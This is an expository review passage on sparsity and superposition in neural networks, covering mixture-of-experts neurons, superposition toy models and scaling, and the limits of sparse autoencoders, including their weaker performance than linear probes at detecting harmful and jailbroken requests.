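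### Sparse only some of the time

In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether common robot simulations have the sparse structure that these models assume. In eight tasks, they calculated how much each variable in the next state responds to a tiny change in each variable in the current state. If one variable never influences another, this derivative is always zero.

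In four of the tasks, no derivative was zero throughout, while in the other four, between 5% and 19% were. Every action influenced every part of the state at some point. But many derivatives were zero part of the time. The dynamics were dense when a robot finger pushed an object and became sparser when the object spun freely.

These results support using a changing graph, as SPARTAN does, rather than a fixed one. They also make the theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues harder to apply to robots, because those theorems rely on a single graph that is always sparse. However, Pandaram and colleagues examined only the simulator's variables, and a different description of the same robot might have fewer dependencies.

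### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest language models use a different kind of modularity. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. A model built this way can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them on any one token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe this design as the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

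Sparse activation, which developers use mainly to save computation, is therefore compatible with very large models. But these models are not evidence that modules can work well while exchanging little information, because each expert receives the token's whole representation and adds its output to the residual stream, which all later layers can read. A mixture of experts restricts only computation, while RIMs also restrict communication.

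### What the experts do

Herbst and colleagues examined whether this sparsity nevertheless makes models easier to interpret. They compared neurons in 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons to detect the concept. If the classifier is accurate with only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept.

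Single neurons in experts often identified a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difference. Sparser routing was also associated with clearer neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%.

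The method may exaggerate the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best layer of a dense model but the best expert from any layer of a mixture-of-experts model, which gave the mixture-of-experts model more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A neuron that detects one of the 58 concepts may also respond to something outside the list, so a high score doesn't prove that it is monosemantic.

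The researchers then used language models to describe hundreds of whole experts and to test the descriptions on new text. To find text on which an expert was important, they looked at what it added to the residual stream rather than at the router's weight, because an expert can receive a token and still output almost nothing. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular kinds of token. Herbst and colleagues found that many had narrower tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

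*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reviews other evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning, often from early in training. Specialisation is stronger when developers balance the use of experts over a large batch of text, possibly because balancing within a small batch forces experts to share the work even if the whole batch is computer code. The paper also cites work showing that switching off individual experts can reliably change a model's behaviour.

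But it cites work showing that many experts across different layers combine to perform a function, so describing experts one at a time could miss it. It also reports a claim by Wang and others (2026) that sparsity makes a model's knowledge more spread out. This could be true even if Herbst and colleagues are right about what experts do. An expert might have a recognisable job, such as closing brackets, while the information needed to recall a single fact is spread across many experts.

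## Superposition and the advantage of packing features together

A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts because the network has more features to represent than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which this happens and worked out when it reduces error. Their results are the strongest technical reason to expect that forcing a network to keep its features apart will make it less capable.

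### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a vector x of n feature values, compresses it to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and b holds an adjustable offset, or bias, for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

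S describes the sparsity of the data, not of the network. Elhage and colleagues expect S to be high in practice, since most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King and most parts of an image don't contain a dog's head.

The best way to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions changes as the features become rarer. The last column follows from the probabilities.

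| How often each feature is zero | What the network learns | Inputs with two or more active features |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features at right angles, the other three missing | 100% |
| 80% of the time | Four features in two opposite pairs, the fifth missing | 26% |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon | 8% |

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is 1 and the rest are 0, WᵀWx gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A slight negative bias removes part of the 0.31, and the network lengthens its weight vectors to offset the bias's effect on the active feature.

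The scheme can fail when two features are active at once. If two non-neighbouring corners both have the value 1, then before the bias the network's output is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so the wrong feature would have the strongest output. But at 90% sparsity only 8% of inputs have two or more active features, and at 99% only about 0.1% do.

### Interference against features gained

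Without the ReLU, packing features together never pays. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss of a linear version behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, which grows when the features' directions overlap. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing one feature and ignoring the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1, gives a loss of 2, and shrinking both weights to their best values lowers the loss only to 1.

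The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference whenever only one of the two features is active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network stores one feature perfectly and outputs the average for the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. The second strategy has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1 its loss is about nine times smaller, while for features that are always active it is four times larger. Elhage and colleagues found such switches between strategies in theory and in trained networks.

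In larger spaces the possible gain is much greater, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features a network can use depends on how it reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this theory. Reading back every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation requires a width that is only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. For some families of tasks, computing with features also requires more width than storing them.

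### Why sparse data favour dense units

When features are sparse in the data, these networks tend to learn dense representations in which features share neurons. A neuron dedicated to a feature that occurs in 1% of inputs is idle 99% of the time. If it serves 50 such independent features, it is active on about 39% of inputs, and the features still rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues show the change in a network with ten features and five neurons. When the features are active at least half the time, each neuron represents one feature and the network drops the other five. When they are active at most 4% of the time, the network represents each feature with a pair of neurons. Five neurons can form ten pairs, so all ten features fit, but each neuron now helps represent four features.

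Superposition also occurs when a network has to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to return the absolute value of each of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so the network could handle only 20 features. All the neurons were monosemantic when the features were always active, and all were highly polysemantic when each feature was active 0.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones.

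Superposition complicates the case for sparse representations. Bengio, Courville and Vincent's prior is that only a few variables matter for any one observation. In the toy model, that same condition makes it advantageous to mix variables in the same neurons. A sparse factor graph doesn't prevent this mixing either, since a network could store the graph's variables in overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues also suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is difficult. Methods like the β-VAE assume that a few important variables explain the data. If thousands of rare variables each matter a little, ten separate latents cannot represent them all.

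Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions produces them even though the directions don't overlap. They therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can still recover the features. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found evidence that early layers use combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons that seem dedicated to one feature. So superposition may be stronger in some layers than in others.

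### Softmax linear units

Two attempts from 2022 to get cleaner neurons are now mainly of historical interest, but they show where the costs come from. The first was a change to the feed-forward layers of language models, which hold the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive weights that sum to one and gives most of the weight to the largest values. A strong signal in one neuron survives, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same. A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should push training towards features that occupy single neurons.

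The change made neurons look more interpretable, but a model with SoLU alone performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. This restored performance to that of an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

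To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron was strongly active, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of the neurons with SoLU and LayerNorm, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In models with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, they succeeded for 42% and 33%, respectively. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so the last difference is about five neurons and could be chance.

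LayerNorm may have restored performance by letting superposition back in. If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern of activity to a quarter of its size, LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation makes it large again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The sorting was not blind and covered only one neuron, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features survive as small activations, which a person looking only at the strongest activations would miss.

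Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many when weakly active. The increase from 35% to 60% is therefore poor evidence that the neurons became monosemantic. Performance fell with SoLU alone and recovered with LayerNorm, which is better evidence that superposition is useful. This evidence is still circumstantial, since LayerNorm could also have helped by making training easier, which was the original reason for adding it.

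### When dedicated neurons cost nothing

In the other early attempt, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with one layer of neurons to recover the features. On average, eight features were active at a time. Unlike in the previous toy model, they could change the number of neurons without changing the number of features or the width of the input.

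With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron each, and five more had two. Ordinary training can therefore produce a less monosemantic network even when a more monosemantic one would reach the same loss.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with every bias near −1 and let the biases rise slowly. This reliably led to tidier networks, and its effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

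- With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was indistinguishable from that of networks trained in the usual way.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, it was slightly higher.
- With more than 512 neurons, so that every feature could have its own, it was lower.

More monosemantic networks also had lower losses on a second task, calculating absolute values. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons.

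Dedicated neurons have no drawback here only if the network already has enough of them, and adding neurons requires more computation. The researchers tried to reduce computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that dense layers remained a better use of computation.

The features also have to be rare. When about 128 were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. This reverses the trend in the first toy model because the input is already compressed. Once too many features are active, the 64 input values no longer contain enough information to separate them, and the network can only approximate them.

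The networks with monosemantic neurons still had superposition in their input, where 512 features overlapped in 64 numbers. In a transformer, the input to a layer of neurons is the residual stream, so a model with perfectly monosemantic neurons could still have a residual stream full of overlapping features.

### Width and loss

Larger language models have lower losses, and the decline follows a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose superposition as one reason for this curve in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used a version of Elhage's toy model in which the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes common features more dominant. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights at every step. With strong decay, the model represented only the most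 common features. When they reversed the decay for short vectors, it represented every feature.

With weak superposition, a network of width m represents about m features and leaves out the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features, which falls as 1/m^(α−1) when α is greater than 1 and features far outnumber dimensions.

With strong superposition, the network represents all the features and the loss comes from their overlaps. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

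(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors it is about 0.00098 at width 1,000 and 0.00048 at width 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the interference, whatever the frequencies of the features. If α is large, rare features with bigger overlaps matter more, and Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was then about 2(α − 1) instead of 1.

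These formulas imply the following reductions in loss when the width doubles:

| α | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

At equal width, the toy networks with stronger superposition had lower losses. The difference matters most when α is near 1, about the value Liu and colleagues measured for token frequencies in language.

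They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that converts the final activations into scores for the next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions was roughly 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of 1/m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, from an earlier study of scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

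Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, though slightly below it. The overlap measurement is weaker evidence, because random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m. Almost any large vocabulary whose directions are well spread out would pass this test. The comparison also doesn't vary superposition in the language models, so it can't show what their loss would be without it.

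### Follow-up work in 2026

Later theory supports the inverse relation between loss and width, but only for sufficiently wide networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with many features. Below a critical width, the network barely represents some features, and the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, the network represents every feature, and the loss falls as 1/m. The loss also grows linearly with the number of active features below the critical width and approximately quadratically above it. A pair of features shows the same contrast when p is small, since ignoring one gives a loss of about p/3 and packing both gives a loss of p²/3.

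*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea from width to training time. In its toy model, how fast the loss falls during training depends on the statistics of the data when there is no superposition, but mixing the features removes this dependence.

The evidence from real language models is harder to interpret because wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as width to the power of 2.52. The number of parameters is also roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so depth grows about as the square root of width. If part of the loss fell inversely with width and part inversely with depth, a fit to width alone would give an exponent between about 0.5 and 1. An exponent of 0.88 is compatible with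 this, so we can't infer from it how much of the loss comes from overlapping features.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits terms for both width and depth, and finds that results from Pythia and Chinchilla are consistent with loss falling inversely with each. It obtains the contribution of width by subtracting a fitted contribution of depth, and describes the Pythia evidence on both as less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the two more directly by varying width and depth across 152 model shapes at fixed parameter budgets. At a fixed size, doubling the width cuts the depth to a quarter, so reducing interference by widening a model also makes it shallower. But the study relates loss to how a trained network's output responds to its input, not to measured overlaps between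 features.

Liu and colleagues also measured overlap only in the language-model head, using tokens in place of features, though earlier layers presumably represent many things that are not tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses.

### Necessary, or only cheap at a fixed width?

There is good evidence that superposition helps at a fixed width. The benefit follows from the mathematics of the toy models, and the results for SoLU without LayerNorm suggest that it also exists in real language models. But a model that performs as if it were 30–50% smaller could in principle make up the difference by being about 1.4 to 2 times as large. This would take considerably more compute, and the penalty grew with scale, but that doesn't show that a capable model without superposition is impossible.

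Superposition in neurons may be avoidable. Elhage and colleagues argue that the real constraint is computation, not the number of neurons. If a model used computation only for active neurons, developers could replace one neuron that serves ten rare features with ten dedicated ones and use about the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models do this partially by skipping whole blocks of neurons, and the researchers predicted that such models would have less superposition. Consistent with this prediction, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that single neurons identify concepts more clearly in experts than in dense models.

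The residual stream is a harder case, since every expert reads from it and writes to it. A model of width 5,000 would have to be ten times as wide to give each of 50,000 tokens its own perpendicular direction. At the same depth, it would need about 100 times as many parameters, and it would still have no perpendicular directions left for the more abstract features it also uses. Superposition in the residual stream may not be necessary in principle, but avoiding it would hardly be practical for current models.

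None of these studies trained a large language model with and without superposition using the same amount of computation, which would be the most direct way to measure how much performance is lost by removing it. Elhage and colleagues also described an option that doesn't affect performance: train an ordinary model, then look for its overlapping feature directions afterwards. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to do this. It is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many features there are, and the model was not trained to make them easy to find.

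## Sparse autoencoders and what their failures say about the sparsity assumption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to describe the activations of a trained model as sums of a few directions from a long list. The sparsity constraint applies only to this description, which may leave out things the model uses.

### A wide dictionary and a penalty

Let x be the activations at one point in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The SAE computes

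f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each entry of f is a hidden unit, which researchers call a latent to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not represent. Each latent's direction is a column of W_d, and the set of directions is the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

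Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without becoming any sparser.

The penalty also makes the latents' activations too small. If a single feature is present with strength a, the activation that minimises the loss is a − λ/2. The top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

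Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of features, that each feature is a single direction whose strength can vary, and that few features are active at once. Superposition was useful in the toy models under these same conditions. Sparse autoencoders also assume that the sparsest accurate description is the one the model uses, and many of their failures come from this assumption.

The sparsity constraint reduces a model's performance when researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Leask and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0% meant replacing a layer's activations with their mean and 100% meant leaving them unchanged. Their smallest SAE, with about 35 latents active on an average token, recovered 88% of the model's performance, and one with twice as many latents recovered 92%. The errors can add up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe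 a related method, the cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of a model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. With these replacements, an 18-layer transformer made the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts.

### What SAEs found in large models

Researchers adopted SAEs quickly because many latents were much easier to understand than neurons. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and found latents for specific things. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. Larger dictionaries contained latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. OpenAI trained top-k SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released SAEs for its open Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models.

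These results show that model activations contain many interpretable directions, but not that the dictionary is complete or that a latent fires whenever its concept is present. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at text that strongly activates it, which reveals little about the cases it misses.

### Why "starts with S" stops firing on "snake"

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a general latent often splits into more specific ones. A latent for mathematics may become separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Such a split is harmless if researchers can find both latents and use them together.

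Absorption is a worse kind of splitting. Suppose a model has a direction s for words that start with S and a perpendicular direction n for "snake", both of length 1. Its activation is s on "sun" and s + n on "snake". A person would want one latent for each direction, with both firing on "snake". But another pair of latents reconstructs the activations just as well at a lower penalty:

| | "Starts with S" latent | "Snake" latent | Penalty on "snake" |
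|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | Fires on "sun" and "snake" | Fires on "snake", adds n | 2 |
| Absorption | Fires on "sun" but not on "snake" | Fires on "snake", adds s + n | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "starts with S" latent reads the direction s − n, so its input is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake". The "snake" latent represents both features. Its combined direction has length √2, so if directions must have length 1, the latent has to fire with strength 1.41. This still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents firing with strength 1 each. Across 1,000 words that start with S, ten of them "snake", absorption reduces the total number of active latents from 1,010 to 1,000.

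Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for two perpendicular features, one of which never occurs without the other. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both are present, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Without a fixed length for the directions, the expected penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The penalty therefore always favours full absorption.

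They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent fired with strength 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. A top-k SAE also showed absorption, because using fewer latents for one pair of features leaves more for the rest.

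In a real model, Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but was silent on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount along that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this information was silent.

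Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Because of absorption, a latent that seems to detect deception could miss some kinds of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not show this.

In the artificial data, every feature was one-dimensional, linear and rarely active, matching the assumptions behind the SAE, but the SAE still found the wrong latents. Absorption therefore shows that the sparsest description of the activations can differ from the features that produced them when some features imply others. Many concepts imply others, since every snake is an animal and every square is a shape. Because absorption occurs even when the features are sparse, it is not evidence that models use dense features.

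### Larger dictionaries don't settle the units

Researchers initially hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They developed two methods to test whether SAEs find such a set.

The first method adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents the same thing, and the new latent should replace an old one. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half as large, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, and one possible response is to train larger ones.

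But larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own latent and use only one at a time, which is sparser but contains no new information. At the extreme, this produces the 1,024-unit code described earlier.

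To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second SAE described each direction with four of its latents on average. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

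The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means that much of what a large dictionary contains does not reduce to these parts. The study also covered only two small models and no very large SAEs. Still, the results suggest that no single dictionary size is correct, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and using the one that suits the task.

The dictionaries aren't unique either. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary.

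There is a mathematical reason to expect some ambiguity. If no two directions in a dictionary have a cosine above μ, then a sum of k directions is guaranteed to have no other description that is as sparse when

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the earlier bound on overlaps implies that μ is at least 0.019. The guarantee then covers at most 26 active latents, which is fewer than most SAEs use. Sparsity alone therefore can't guarantee a unique combination of latents here, even with a fixed dictionary, though this is a worst case and typical combinations may still be unique.

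### Days of the week

Some features may not be single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

A circle and a pair of ordinary features both need two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues distinguish them by whether they are reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, might be an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8,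 and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

An SAE breaks up the circle because of its sparsity penalty. It could describe the plane with four directions, a positive and a negative one for each axis, but for seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the penalty would then average 1.27 per day. With seven directions, one for each day, the penalty is exactly 1. Training therefore favours seven latents, and nothing in the SAE's output indicates that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed. They propose revising the superposition hypothesis so that models store many sparse, low-dimensional features that need not be one-dimensional, while keeping the assumption that features are rarely active.

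They also report that changing the circular representations affected how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes a certain number of days after another. They took this as evidence that the circle is the basic unit in these calculations.

More recent work makes the circle look less continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle at a constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, which suggests that positions between days don't represent times of day. A change of the same size along a separate direction for early and late shifted the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence didn't make clear which of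 two days it was about, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the edge from one day to the other.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. So a separate latent for each day may be less misleading than it first seemed, although it still misses the order of the days. They caution that scores for the weekday tokens account for much of the step-like pattern, and that concepts with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently. They also cite Feucht and others (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate. The weekday circle is therefore good evidence that one-dimensional features can miss structure, but how much of it the model uses remains disputed.

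### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting user requests with harmful intent. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team compared a linear probe, a classifier that uses all of the model's activations at one layer, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE latents.

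This was a direct test of sparsity as an inductive bias. The team expected a classifier with access to only a few meaningful latents to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so to generalise better to new data sets and jailbreaks. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from a different distribution.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of request | New data sets and jailbreaks |
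|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Failed to fit the training data | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Did well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on new kinds of request than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, so choosing too few latents can't fully explain the result.

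Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for inspecting data. The latents revealed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns too. They also tested SAE probes under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels, and the probes did not consistently beat ordinary baselines.

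The DeepMind result has less clear implications for how models represent things. Smith and colleagues consider two explanations possible. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe combines many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have a direction for harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. In either case, a sparse description generalised worse than a dense one on this task, the opposite of what supporters of the sparsity prior would expect. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research, partly because other groups had found similar results for other uses, such as making a model forget information. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour.

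### Correcting the prior

One reply is that these failures come from a crude prior, which researchers should replace with a better one. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes this argument geometrically. An SAE's encoder determines which regions of activation space can switch a latent on, and the latent can be monosemantic only if the activations for its concept occupy such a region. Choosing an encoder therefore means assuming something about how concepts are arranged, even if the designer doesn't intend to.

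For example, each latent in a standard SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for one concept form a small cluster and those for another surround it, no flat boundary can separate them, so no latent can fire on the inner concept alone, however large the dictionary is. An encoder that measured the distance to the centre of the cluster could separate them. On this view, a designer who knows something about how concepts are arranged should build that knowledge into the SAE.

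*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to curved features, such as circles. It distinguishes between dictionary elements used as directions, which an SAE can scale freely, and those used as landmark points, which it can only average. If the days of the week are seven landmarks evenly spaced on a circle, any mixture of Monday and Tuesday lies on the straight line between them. The midpoint of that line is at 90% of the circle's radius, so landmarks approximate the shape quite well. Combinations of directions can match the circle exactly, but they can also produce points far outside it.

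The standard loss also ignores the order of the text. It treats each token's activations as a separate example, so shuffling the tokens after computing their activations would not change the loss. But the subject of a paragraph usually stays the same from one word to the next, while the part of speech changes constantly. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes assumptions about time as inductive biases that interpretability methods lack.

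Absorption needs a different correction. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts. If the smallest part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "snake", the general latent has to fire on "snake" for that part to reconstruct the activation well. Smith and colleagues considered this promising because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to reduce both absorption and the combining of features.

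These proposals keep sparsity but add assumptions about geometry, time or hierarchy, much as disentanglement researchers added assumptions after Locatello and colleagues' theorem. This makes the approach harder to test, because if an SAE with one prior fails, its designers can always try another. A new prior should therefore count as better only if it improves results on tasks it was not designed for. Lower reconstruction error isn't enough, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that it may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

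### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A more radical reply is that activations are the wrong thing to decompose. An SAE describes the patterns that appear in a model on a particular set of texts, but the model's weights determine what it does with them. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components,

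θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training optimises the components to add up to the original weights, to each be as simple as possible, and to reproduce the network's output on any one input using only a few of them.

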